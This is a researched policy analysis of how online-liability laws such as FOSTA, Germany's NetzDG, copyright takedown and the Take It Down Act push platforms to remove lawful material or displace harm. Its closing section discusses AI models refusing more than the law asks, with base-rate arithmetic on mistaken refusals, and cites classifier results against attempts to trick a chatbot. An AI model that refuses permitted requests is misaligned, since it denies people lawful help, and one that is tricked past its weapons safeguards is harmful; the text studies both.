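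The cutoff also depends on how much the item earns the platform. At the same rate of enforcement, a dating site that makes $10 from a member's profile could keep the profile until the chance that it was illegal reached about 65 percent. Under this model, platforms would therefore remove free listings and one-off posts first, and accept more legal risk on content from paying customers.

The model assumes that the platform knows *p*, but finding out costs money. A moderator who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on a post costs the company about 17 cents, or 17 times what the post brings in. Honoring every complaint, or removing a whole category of posts, can be cheaper than reviewing each one. The model also leaves out reputation and the loss of users, which could lead a platform to remove more posts or fewer, because people leave sites that keep deleting their posts as well as sites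 full of abuse.

Finally, some laws put a platform at legal risk only after someone complains. Under those laws, how many lawful items platforms remove depends heavily on how many mistaken or dishonest complaints they receive.

### The services that closed after FOSTA

FOSTA made it a crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. The law also narrowed Section 230 so that trafficking victims can now bring federal civil suits against a service that knowingly took part in the trafficking, and states can prosecute conduct that would break the federal trafficking law or the new prostitution provision. Congress applied these changes to past conduct as well.

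Under federal law, sex trafficking involves a minor or the use of force, fraud or coercion, while prostitution need not involve any of these. Although Congress presented FOSTA as a law against trafficking, the crime it created covers a good deal of consensual activity between adults. A website that wanted to avoid liability therefore had to consider both trafficking and consensual prostitution.

Craigslist closed its personals, which ran from casual sex to a category called "strictly platonic," before the president had signed the bill. The company told users that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not put its other services at risk. The decision fits the model because the personals were free to post, so they earned Craigslist little or nothing directly, while a conviction or a large damages award could have threatened the rest of the business.

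Other services closed or cut features that year, for reasons that were not always FOSTA.

| Service | What happened in 2018 | What people used it for | Evidence that FOSTA was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist personals | Closed in the US in March | Dating and casual sex, with some prostitution ads | Strong: the company named the bill |
| Pounced.org | Closed in the spring | Dating among furries, fans of animal characters with human traits | Strong: the operators named the law |
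| The Erotic Review | Blocked US visitors in April | Customers' reviews of escorts | Strong: the site named the law |
| Reddit | Banned several escort forums in March | Discussing and arranging paid sex | Moderate: the timing fits, but the same new policy banned trade in guns and drugs |
| Tumblr | Banned most adult images in December | Art, pornography and much else | Weak: Apple had just dropped the app over child abuse images |
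| Backpage | The FBI seized it in April | Classified ads, including ads for trafficked people | None: the seizure came five days before FOSTA became law |

Pounced.org is the clearest case of a service that had little to do with trafficking. People also used Craigslist's personals mostly for ordinary dating, though some used them for commercial sex. Craigslist had closed its adult services section in 2010 under pressure from state attorneys general, and some of that section's advertisers had moved to the personals. The Erotic Review, by contrast, existed to help customers choose among prostitutes, so a legislator who voted for FOSTA could reasonably count its withdrawal as a success for the law.

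Craigslist also shut its section for therapeutic services, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Portland, Oregon, had advertised. He later joined a lawsuit against FOSTA because he had lost a main source of clients. Nobody had accused him of wrongdoing, but he lost the section because sellers of sex also used the word "massage," and Craigslist would have had to tell their ads from his.

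FOSTA may not have required these closures. Its basic crime requires intent, which the operator of a general dating site presumably lacks. But the statute also used terms such as "facilitate" and "reckless disregard" that courts had not yet interpreted, which gave cautious lawyers reason to worry. Judges later read the statute more narrowly than many services had feared, but the personals had closed long before then. How the closures affected sex advertising and trafficking is a separate question from how much lawful activity they ended.

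### Mistaken notices in copyright

FOSTA left each service to guess which users were dangerous, while copyright's notice and takedown system relies on complaints. The person who posted the material can answer a complaint with a counter-notice, and the host can restore the material after ten days.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied a random sample of the more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen, a public archive of such notices, received over six months in 2013. Nearly all concerned links in Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students checked about 1,800 requests by hand, comparing each sender's claim with the material it targeted.

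TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that researchers judged 28.4 percent of the requests to be of questionable validity. In 4.2 percent of requests, the page did not contain the work in question at all, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests across the whole archive. In another 15 percent, it was unclear whether the sender had properly identified the work or the supposed copy. One request in 14 raised an issue of fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, for instance in a parody or a review.

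A "questionable" request did not necessarily remove lawful speech. Some requests pointed to websites that had already shut down, so removing the links harmed no one. A notice that describes a film badly may still point to a pirated copy, and over two-thirds of all the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where piracy is common. The 4.2 percent figure is a better estimate of plain mistakes, but it covers the requests that copyright owners sent, and the rate among those Google granted may differ.

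Problems were much more common in a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, where 70 percent raised serious questions about their validity. But one person had sent 53 percent of the requests in the sample, and Urban and colleagues thought all of that person's requests were probably invalid. About 36 percent of the remaining requests were doubtful. Their senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, and they tended to target social media, blogs and personal websites, where a mistake is more likely to remove somebody's own expression.

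The same sample shows how much a complaint system depends on who uses it. Sending a notice costs almost nothing, so one determined person can send more bad notices than everyone else combined. A host must then either pay to check each notice or remove whatever that person objects to.

Counter-notices should correct such mistakes, but people hardly ever send them. Urban and colleagues found none in either sample, and the companies they interviewed described the procedure as impractical and rarely used. On many file-sharing sites, this is probably because most people who lose material know they had no right to post it. Ordinary users, however, may be deterred because they have to make a sworn statement and agree to a court's jurisdiction to get a video or a blog post back. The owner of a page that drops out of search results may never learn that anyone complained.

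The researchers also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most services still received few notices and had people review them. Some large services received so many that they processed nearly all of them automatically. Others went beyond the law by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners take material down directly. These extra measures are the most direct evidence that a safe harbor can lead companies to do more than it requires, although pressure from large copyright owners and private contracts with them also contributed. Smaller services said they feared having to adopt such systems and could not afford them.

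Google helped fund this work through a gift, and it had an interest in showing that many notices are bad. The researchers say no funder directed the study or saw its results before publication. Still, the sample comes mostly from one Google service over six months, so we can learn little from it about how a small web forum treats a complaint.

### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) offers a rare chance to study fines for leaving unlawful speech online. From January 2018, it required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to decide most other cases within seven days. Networks risked fines of up to €50 million but faced no penalty for removing lawful posts. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the law.

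NetzDG was broader than a typical narrow liability rule because it covered 21 kinds of illegal content, including incitement to hatred, insult and defamation. But it created the one-sided risk that worries critics of narrow rules, and researchers have reached very different conclusions about its effects.

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tracked comments on large media and political pages in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in the summer of 2023. Researchers checked Facebook every ten minutes and YouTube every eight to see which comments disappeared. Legal experts then assessed up to 1,000 of the deleted comments from each platform in each country.

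| Country | Facebook comments deleted | Share of those that were lawful | YouTube comments deleted | Share of those that were lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may explain why the lawful share of deleted comments was highest in Germany. The table gives only modest support for this. Sweden had no such law, yet 94.6 percent of the comments deleted there were also lawful. On Facebook, the share of comments deleted was about half as large on German pages as on French ones. Only YouTube fits this explanation, with the most deletion in Germany.

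A more basic problem with the 99.7 percent is that nearly all comments on a politician's page are lawful, so even a moderator who deleted at random would mostly delete lawful ones. Spam is usually lawful too. The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and NetzDG put pressure only on the platform. If the law discouraged people from posting illegal comments, the lawful share of deletions would rise even if the platform removed no more lawful comments than before.

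Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, came closer to identifying the moderators' reasons for deleting posts. An unnamed, medium-sized German forum gave them access to its moderation decisions from early 2019. Two advanced law students assessed 800 deleted posts and 800 posts from the forum as a whole, without knowing what the moderators had decided or that one set consisted of deleted posts. Senior lawyers resolved the students' disagreements.

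The moderators gave "legal" reasons for 29 of the 800 deletions, and the researchers agreed with only 3. For 21 of the others, the researchers found no justification in the law or in the forum's own rules. The deleted posts included advice on which black shoes to buy and on choosing a computer. Yet in the sample of all posts, the researchers found 5 illegal ones that the moderators had left up.

The forum removed some lawful posts and left some illegal ones up, which looks more like poor legal judgment than excessive caution. Fear of liability should produce many errors of the first kind and few of the second. The researchers themselves took up to 53 minutes to assess a single post, longer than any commercial moderator has. Twenty-nine decisions on one forum are also a small sample. NetzDG exempted smaller networks, so the law may have had nothing to do with the mistakes.

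By contrast, Echikson and Knodt (2018) concluded in *Germany's NetzDG* that the law had not produced a "take down, ask later" approach. They examined the reports that companies had to publish on complaints from the first half of 2018. Twitter removed 10.8 percent of the items that users reported under the law, Facebook 21.2 percent and YouTube 27.1 percent, so these companies were not deleting every item that drew a complaint. YouTube and Twitter each handled more than 200,000 items.

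However, their figures leave out most removals made under a platform's own rules. Facebook first checked a reported post against its worldwide community standards. If the post broke them, Facebook deleted it everywhere and did not count it as a NetzDG removal. Facebook had also put its NetzDG complaint form several clicks away in its help center and received only 1,704 complaints through it. In 2019, German authorities fined the company for publishing an incomplete count. So a platform could respond to the law by enforcing its own rules more strictly, with almost no effect on the official numbers. On the law's first day in force, Twitter blocked a far-right politician's post about Muslims. It later suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking that post, citing its own standards.

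Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, tested instead whether the law reduced hatred. They used software to score how offensive tweets were, and compared Twitter users who had been especially hostile before the law with other users. After the law took effect, the hostile group's tweets about refugees became 19 percent less offensive. The law also seems to have reduced attacks on refugees, which fell by an extra 1 percent for each additional standard deviation in a town's per-capita number of Facebook followers of the far-right party AfD. A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggests that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year in Germany.

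The same study found that platforms covered by the law gained 8.1 percent more users than expected from trends elsewhere. If that is right, removing abuse can pay for itself, and the simple model omits a benefit of moderation. But the researchers did not count the lawful posts that disappeared. Their data contain only tweets that survived, so they cannot distinguish posts Twitter deleted from posts people chose not to write. They found no increase in talk about censorship, which is at best weak evidence that little censorship took place. Two of them, Müller and Schwarz (2025), have since acknowledged in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that removing posts may distort online speech. They recommend clear, narrow rules and suggest that language models might soften hateful wording instead of deleting it.

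These findings are compatible, since NetzDG could have reduced violence, left most formal complaints unsuccessful and still led platforms to delete many harmless comments under their own rules. None of the four studies compares deletions of lawful content before and after the law, and without that comparison the deletions cannot be attributed to NetzDG.

The wording of the penalty may also explain why the platforms rejected so many complaints. Germany could fine a company only for systematic failures, so wrongly leaving up a single post cost it nothing. In the formula, *L* for any one post was close to zero, so the cutoff was high. A law that fines companies for each post they wrongly leave up should make them more cautious.

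### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act's maximum penalty applies to each violation, so a platform can be penalized for each mistake. The 48-hour removal deadline covers the image in the request and any identical copies the platform knows of. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the covered platforms as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content.

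To make a valid request, the person depicted or someone acting for them must sign it, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. They do not have to prove the lack of consent. The Act protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals and gives the person who posted the image no way to file a counter-notice. Copyright law does have a procedure for restoring removed material, though people seldom use it.

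These requests are hard to judge because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. A photograph that an adult performer sold under contract can look exactly like one that a former partner stole. The performer might request removal because they regret the sale, or a competitor might impersonate the performer to damage a business. A platform could ask the uploader for the contract, but it has two days to act and gains almost nothing by keeping the picture up. If it wrongly decides to remove the picture, it must also remove identical copies across the site. News images are also at risk because the Act's exception for matters of public concern applies to its criminal provisions but not to its removal provisions.

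Fast removal also protects victims, who can lose a job or a friend within hours of an image appearing. A counter-notice that put the picture back while the parties argued would repeat the injury. Most people who ask a website to take down a nude picture of themselves are presumably telling the truth. If so, even a platform that granted every request without review would mostly remove images the law is meant to cover. The copyright evidence shows what can happen when requests are automated and easy to send. A signed request about one's own body may attract less abuse, but that is a guess, and a single prolific sender was enough to distort the image-search sample.

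The FTC (2026) says its chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Snapchat, in the week before enforcement began on May 19, 2026. The agency also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) describes a second set of letters to sites that offer to undress people in photographs. According to the FTC's text, the letters tell those sites to comply immediately but make no formal finding that they broke the law. In late September, the agency was still explaining to the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline.

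All of this favors removal. The FTC invites complaints about images that stay up, but the Act doesn't require it to look for lawful images that were taken down. Unlike NetzDG, the Act also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse. The FTC's announcements from May set out the penalties and the complaint process but contain no removal figures. Without those figures, the claim that the Act causes over-removal rests on its incentives and on the experience with copyright.

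### What it would take to measure lost speech

Craigslist closed its personals, and about 4 percent of the copyright requests in one large sample named the wrong page. How much lawful speech disappeared as a result has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong. Some people who had used the personals for dating moved to Tinder or another app and lost very little. Google may have refused some of the mistaken requests, and pages removed from its search results still exist. In Germany, a newspaper's moderator may have deleted a harmless comment for personal reasons rather than legal ones.

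The inference that these laws lead platforms to remove lawful material is strongest when a whole service closes. Closing a dating site for furries clearly ended a lot of lawful conversation, even without a review of individual posts. The inference is weakest for large platforms, which deleted lawful material under their own rules long before these laws existed and would have continued without them.

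In principle, researchers could get better evidence by comparing networks just above and just below NetzDG's threshold of two million users, before and after 2018, with lawyers assessing deleted posts blind, as Wagner and colleagues did. But few networks were near the threshold, and the study would work only if someone had saved the deleted posts. Removals of intimate images are harder to audit. To check whether a platform was right to remove an image, an auditor would have to look at a picture that someone had just asked to have taken down, and then ask that person whether they had really objected to it.

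## Did the harm fall, or move to other services?

A legislator who voted for FOSTA might accept the loss of some lawful dating ads if traffickers sold fewer people as a result. Nobody can tell from the website closures whether that happened, because the sites' users could go elsewhere.

Suppose a law covers some services but not others. Harmful activity falls from 100 units to 60 on the covered services and rises from 10 to 40 elsewhere. Of the 40 units that left the covered services, 30 moved elsewhere, so 75 percent of the fall was displacement. Measuring only the covered services would show a 40 percent improvement and miss this displacement.

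The move can also change how much harm each unit does. A foreign website might ignore complaints that an American one would have answered. If each unit elsewhere does 1.5 times as much harm, the law makes things worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on covered services | 100 | 60 |
| Activity elsewhere | 10 | 40 |
| Total activity | 110 | 100 |
| Total harm, counting each unit elsewhere as 1.5 | 115 | 120 |

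More generally, let *d* be the share of the fall that moves elsewhere, and *h* the harm that a unit does there compared with a unit on a covered service. Each unit that leaves a covered service removes 1 unit of harm and adds *hd*, so total harm rises if

*hd* > 1.

If 75 percent of the activity moves, total harm rises only if the new places are over a third more harmful than the old ones. If 95 percent moves, they need to be only about 5 percent more harmful. If the new places are less harmful, total harm falls even if all the activity moves.

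To use the formula, a researcher needs to know how activity would have changed without the law, because a rise elsewhere that would have happened anyway is not displacement. This is unusually hard to determine for FOSTA.

### Three weeks in 2018

The Senate passed FOSTA on March 21, 2018, and Craigslist closed its personals two days later. Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6, and the president signed FOSTA on April 11. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that the seizure and the signing were too close together for anyone to attribute later changes in the market to either one.

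The seizure of Backpage did not depend on FOSTA, since prosecutors charged its operators under older statutes on racketeering and money laundering. FOSTA therefore should not be credited with removing Backpage, or blamed for everything that followed April 2018, because the seizure caused part of it. Craigslist's decision is easier to attribute to FOSTA because the company named the bill, but only two weeks separated that decision from the seizure, too short a time to measure its effects alone.

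A market can move to another site even without a new statute. When Craigslist, then the leading site for sex ads, closed its adult section in 2010, buyers and sellers shifted to Backpage, which became the market leader, according to GAO. In 2018, Congress passed a law aimed largely at Backpage.

### Where the advertisements went

The number of online sex ads fell at first. By November 2018 it had recovered on the leading escort sites, according to figures from the software company Marinus Analytics, reported in *Online sex ads rebound, months after shutdown of Backpage* (Tarinelli, 2018).

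Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*. They treated the closure of Craigslist's personals and the seizure of Backpage as a single shock and studied its effect on advertising, arrests and violent crime. Most of the sites' advertisers and users quickly moved to other sites, many of them offshore, and the volume of ads recovered. Several American escort sites also moved their domains abroad. Zeng and colleagues describe Craigslist's personals as dominated by ads for paid sex. If so, closing them disrupted less ordinary dating than the personals' categories suggest.

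Ad counts are an imperfect measure of how many people are selling sex, or being sold. When one dominant site is replaced by many small ones, a seller may post the same ad on several of them. Scams also became more common on advertising sites after Backpage closed, according to a 2019 report by the software company childsafe.ai that GAO cites. The company's chief executive thought the new sites could not attract or afford staff able to screen ads as Backpage had. Duplicate ads and scams would both make the recovery in ads look larger than the recovery in sales.

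Police records avoid that problem, but the shutdown study's estimates from them are uncertain. Goldman's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* reports that sex trafficking cases fell by 2.5 percent and prostitution arrests rose by 5.7 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Goldman thinks this fits reports that police turned from rescuing trafficking victims to ordinary prostitution enforcement, though the pattern could easily be chance.

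Even a precise estimate would cover only the trafficking that police found. If the closures made victims harder to find and the share of cases that police detected fell by 20 percent, a 2.5 percent drop in recorded cases would mean that trafficking had risen by about 22 percent. If that share had instead risen by 10 percent, the same drop would mean that trafficking had fallen by about 11 percent. These changes in detection are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

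Homicides are less likely to go unrecorded. Economists had earlier linked the opening of Craigslist's erotic services section to a 17 percent fall in killings of women, which suggested that closing such sites could lead to more killings. But the shutdown study found no significant change in female homicides or rapes. One plausible explanation is that most sellers moved to another website rather than to the street, so they kept much of the protection of working online.

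Zeng, Smith and Danaher conclude that closing a few prominent sites is unlikely to do much about trafficking by itself. They suggest that having internet providers block sites might work better. This would reach offshore services without their operators' cooperation. Goldman objects that blocking would only scatter the ads again.

### Investigations became harder

Supporters of FOSTA argued that it would give law enforcement agencies tools to pursue websites commonly used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). Prosecutors hardly used those tools in the first three years.

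GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran sites for buying and selling sex. Only one, a June 2020 case against the owner of CityXGuide, used FOSTA's aggravated offense, which carries up to 25 years in prison. A 2019 case included FOSTA's basic offense, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count without sending it to the jury.

Victims had no more success with FOSTA's new right to damages for aggravated violations. By March 2021 one person had sued under it, asking for $26 million, and the court had dismissed the case. No court had ordered a convicted site owner to compensate victims under FOSTA. This count leaves out suits that relied on FOSTA's narrowing of Section 230 and an older trafficking statute, so it doesn't show whether the law helped victims in court.

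Justice Department officials said there were few prosecutions under FOSTA because the law was new and could punish only conduct after April 2018, and because racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, told Filter, a magazine about drug policy and harm reduction, that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years. Its 25-year maximum sentence also exceeds the usual penalties under the older statutes. But if those statutes already worked, FOSTA's new crime filled a smaller gap than Congress had supposed.

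Although the law was rarely used, many operators moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal, apparently to avoid American prosecution. This made the remaining investigations harder, because evidence from a foreign company may require a formal request to its government, which can take months or years. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and agents knew how the site worked. After it closed, the FBI's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators was "significantly decreased", according to a 2019 FBI document quoted by GAO.

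Payments also became harder to trace as sites accepted virtual currency, store gift cards and other substitutes for bank cards. Traffickers increasingly used social media, dating and messaging apps, some of which encrypt messages or delete them automatically. These changes raise *h* in the formula, because a victim whom police cannot find may remain with a trafficker longer.

The FBI gave no figures to support its assessment, and it was the seizure, not FOSTA, that ended Backpage's cooperation. Backpage also gave traffickers a large market and disguised some of their ads. Police might reasonably prefer a well-documented marketplace to a dispersed one, but only if the extra victims they find outnumber the extra victims it helps traffickers sell. No study has estimated both numbers.

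The Human Trafficking Institute, a nonprofit that tracks federal cases, recorded fewer defendants who found buyers through Backpage after April 2018 and more who used other platforms. This is good evidence that traffickers changed sites. But prosecution statistics are poor evidence of whether trafficking fell, because the Justice Department had been bringing fewer trafficking cases since 2015 for its own reasons.

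### People who sell sex

Adults who sold sex by choice also depended on the closed sites, and the closures hurt them. Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and their allies, surveyed these adults about eighteen months after FOSTA became law. Blunt and Wolf's *Erased* reports answers from 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street.

Among the online group, 72.5 percent said their finances had become less stable since April 2018. About 81 percent had difficulty advertising, and almost 46 percent could not afford an ad. Forty percent said that more than half of their clients had come from Backpage. Some had lost the websites they used to check whether a new client had a history of violence. A few described going back to a pimp or to an ordinary job that did not accommodate their disability.

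The street group, members of a mutual-aid organization in western Massachusetts, noticed much less change. Most had never relied on online ads, and only 19 percent reported greater financial instability. However, 40 percent said they had seen more people working on the street. Such displacement would be particularly dangerous if it were widespread, but the respondents came from one small area and may have been describing the same newcomers.

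The survey's findings on violence are often taken to show that attacks increased. Blunt and Wolf's table shows something less definite:

| Experienced violence | Online group | Street group |
|---|---|---|
| At any time before April 2018 | 36% | 22.8% |
| Since April 2018 | 33.8% | 13.9% |

The accompanying text describes the 33.8 percent as people who reported an *increase* in violence from clients, and elsewhere puts that figure at 36 percent. But someone could experience violence after April 2018 without experiencing more of it than before. However, the period before that date could cover someone's whole career, while the period after it was less than two years, so nearly equal percentages could reflect a higher rate of violence after the closures. They could also reflect fresher memories, or a greater willingness among people who had recently been hurt to fill in the survey.

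The sample also limits what anyone can infer from the other percentages. Hacking//Hustling recruited the online group through Twitter and a New York coalition that campaigns to decriminalize sex work, so people who disliked FOSTA were probably more likely to respond. Anyone who had lost internet access or left the trade was less likely to see the survey. Of the 98 online respondents, 68 were white and 22 either lived outside the United States or gave no location. The survey had no comparison group of people unaffected by the closures. Blunt and Wolf acknowledge that this was a convenience sample and that the street results are largely inconclusive. They asked about changes since April 2018, not about FOSTA itself, because they could not separate the law's effects from those of the seizure.

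The survey shows that many people lost income and safety tools, and how this happened. A person who can't pay rent has less freedom to turn down a frightening client. A survey of this kind cannot show how common these losses were or whether trafficking fell, so Blunt and Wolf go beyond their data when they conclude that FOSTA did nothing to combat trafficking.

### Smaller, dearer or harder to enter?

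Supporters can defend the closures while accepting that many buyers and sellers moved, because a market scattered over dozens of unfamiliar sites may be smaller, more expensive, or harder to enter. Eight days after the Senate vote, the staff of Representative Ann Wagner, who had introduced the House bill, told an anti-trafficking coalition that the bill was already "disrupting demand for sex trafficking." C-Fam, a socially conservative advocacy group, reported that buyers of sex had been calling Wagner's office.

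The advertising data support the claim that the market shrank for the first few months. Ad volume then recovered, so the claim that the market stayed smaller depends on whether scams and duplicates inflated the later counts. Even a temporary drop may have spared some people harm, though no study estimates how many.

The evidence that prices rose is better. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a draft conference paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, uses prices as an indirect sign of how many minors traffickers were selling. If FOSTA made minors harder to sell, fewer would reach the market, and buyers would pay more for the youngest people still in it. The researchers collected reviews from Erotic Monkey, a site where buyers rate escorts, from July 2017 to December 2018. Their main analysis covers 4,730 reviews of 1,838 people. It compares how hourly prices changed for the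 youngest group with how they changed for everyone else, adjusting for city, month, services offered and the seller's characteristics.

The site did not let reviewers list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to guess who was a minor. Their simpler method counts people whom every reviewer placed in the 18–24 group. The other method estimates each person's year of birth:

1. The program starts with a guess at everyone's year of birth.
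2. It uses those guesses to calculate how often reviewers put people of each true age into each listed age group.
3. It then revises each birth year to the one that makes that person's reviews most likely.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

Reviews spread over many years help narrow the range. If reviewers kept listing someone as 18–24 for nine years, that person was probably under 18 at the start, since the group spans only seven years of age.

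After March 2018, prices for the youngest group rose relative to those of other sellers, by about 14 percent under the simpler method and about 16 percent under the other. More flexible statistical models gave estimates of 7 to 17 percent, though a few were too imprecise to rule out no change. The two groups' prices had moved in parallel before the law passed. When the researchers shuffled the ages at random 1,000 times, few of the results were as large as the real one.

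This is the best quantitative evidence in FOSTA's favor, and it measures something that the recorded trafficking cases miss, but it has several weaknesses. The estimate is relative, so prices for older sellers may have fallen while prices for the youngest stayed the same. Blunt and Wolf's respondents did report losing money. The program that estimated ages was trained without verified ages, so nobody knows how many of the people it labeled as minors were adults. The Erotic Review, a larger competitor of Erotic Monkey, also blocked American visitors in April 2018, just as the study's "after" period began. Searches for Erotic Monkey then rose, which suggests that many of the Erotic Review's customers switched to it. If those customers were wealthier and preferred young sellers, they could have raised young sellers' prices without any change in how many minors traffickers sold.

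Even if supply did shrink, the size of the drop can't be calculated from the price alone. If buyers purchase 0.5 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price, a 14 percent increase would mean about 7 percent fewer sales. If buyers are less sensitive to price, sales would fall by less. The study also has the same timing problem, because its "after" period includes the Backpage seizure.

The evidence on entry is mixed. Two surviving advertising sites, Adultsearch and Slixa, added notices against trafficking within a few months of FOSTA's passage. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found nothing similar on Backpage or Craigslist. Such notices are easy to post, and their effect depends on whether anyone enforces them. Advertising also became harder for the people Hacking//Hustling surveyed. Free ads had mattered most to those with little money, while a trafficker who sells several people may find it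 easier to pay for ads.

Some barriers fell for buyers. Childsafe.ai reported growing use of "hobby boards," where customers review sellers and discuss prices in detail, partly because these were more reliable than scam-ridden ad sites. Its chief executive also described a leading "sugar dating" site, which introduces wealthy customers to people who expect gifts or money in return. Visitors who came from a search engine saw an advertisement for generous men and attractive women, but those who came from an escort site saw the service promoted as an alternative to escorts. GAO investigators reproduced this result. A site like that can bring in customers who would never have visited Backpage. The Erotic Review reopened to American visitors in December 2019, about twenty months after blocking them.

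Researchers have still not measured some of FOSTA's most important effects. In a systematic review of research on technology and sex trafficking, Lindsay Gezinski and Kwynn Gonzalez-Pons call for a full study of the law's costs and benefits, including whether trafficking shrank or only changed platforms (quoted in Goldman, *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA*). They also ask whether police have identified fewer victims since the law passed, and whether cases are harder to build without the digital records the old sites kept.

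Gezinski and Gonzalez-Pons point out that many young people post their own ads and that some have no trafficker, though the law still counts a minor who trades sex as a trafficking victim. Closing a website may take away a trafficker's means of finding buyers, but it does not give a homeless sixteen-year-old somewhere to live. If statistics count minors with and without traffickers together, the total can hide opposite effects on the two groups.

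### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages make displacement easier to study, because states adopted them at different times and no national police raid coincided with them. Louisiana's law, the first, took effect in January 2023. It covers sites where more than a third of the material is pornographic and sets penalties of up to $5,000 a day. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version 6 to 3 in June 2025. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

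Pornhub, one of the two largest pornography sites, introduced age checks in Louisiana and withdrew from nearly all the other states as their laws took effect. XVideos, the other, operates from the Czech Republic and ignored the laws. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to measure the loss at Pornhub and the gain at XVideos. They estimated how searches in each state would have changed without a law, based on searches in states that had not adopted one. They registered their predictions in advance and got similar results under many alternative assumptions.

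| Google search | Change over the first three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | Down 51% |
| XVideos | Up 48.1% |
| VPN services | Up 23.6% |
| "Porn" | Up 4.3% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user in Texas appear to be somewhere else, letting them get around both the age check and Pornhub's own block. The rise in VPN searches is also relevant to the shutdown study's suggestion that internet providers block offshore sex-ad sites, because a VPN could get around that block too. The small increase in searches for "porn" may include people looking for sites below the one-third threshold, which the laws don't cover.

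The 48 percent gain in searches for XVideos and the 51 percent loss for Pornhub do not show that almost everyone moved, because Google reports each search term on its own scale. If the two sites had attracted equal numbers of searches before the laws, the gain at XVideos would equal 94 percent of Pornhub's loss. If XVideos had started with half as many, it would equal only 47 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), also estimates that the two sites together had only about 40 percent of the market.

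Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell. That is plausible, since some people won't look for a substitute, but their search data cannot confirm it. Searches track visits fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos against an independent measure of web traffic. But a Texan who searches for Pornhub through a VPN may show up in another state's figures, in which case the study would count them as having left the site even if they still visit it.

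The laws exist to protect children, but the data also don't include ages. Perhaps adults who did not want to show identification account for most of the move to XVideos, while many children saw less pornography. Google's totals would look the same if teenagers had switched first and adults had given up.

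## Will AI models refuse more than the law asks?

A website that fears liability can remove a post or shut down. An AI developer can act earlier, by making its model refuse to produce the fake nude or the dangerous advice. How much lawful material this also blocks depends partly on how precisely the developer can limit refusals to requests that would create liability.

### How a developer makes a model decline

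Most chatbots learn to refuse requests late in training. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should refuse, with suitable replies, or rewards it for refusing them. Because the model learns from examples instead of a stated rule, the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers can end up somewhere the developer did not intend, and testing is the only way to find it. Trained refusals also apply wherever the model is used, which makes training a clumsy way to comply with one state's law.

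A classifier, a separate program that scores each request or answer and blocks anything above a threshold, is easier to adjust. The developer can move the threshold without retraining the main model, and can set a stricter one for Minnesota. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe classifiers they built to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The share of ordinary traffic refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

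A filter for fake nudes is harder to get right than one for nerve agents, because many more people edit beach photos than ask innocently about nerve agents. Suppose users send a million photo edits, and 1,000 of them are attempts at nudification. A filter that catches 99 percent of the attempts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else would block 990 bad requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. If 650,000 of the million were attempts, the same filter would wrongly block only 3,500 requests, or about half a percent of its refusals. Most of an accurate filter's refusals can therefore be mistakes once the abuse has become rare.

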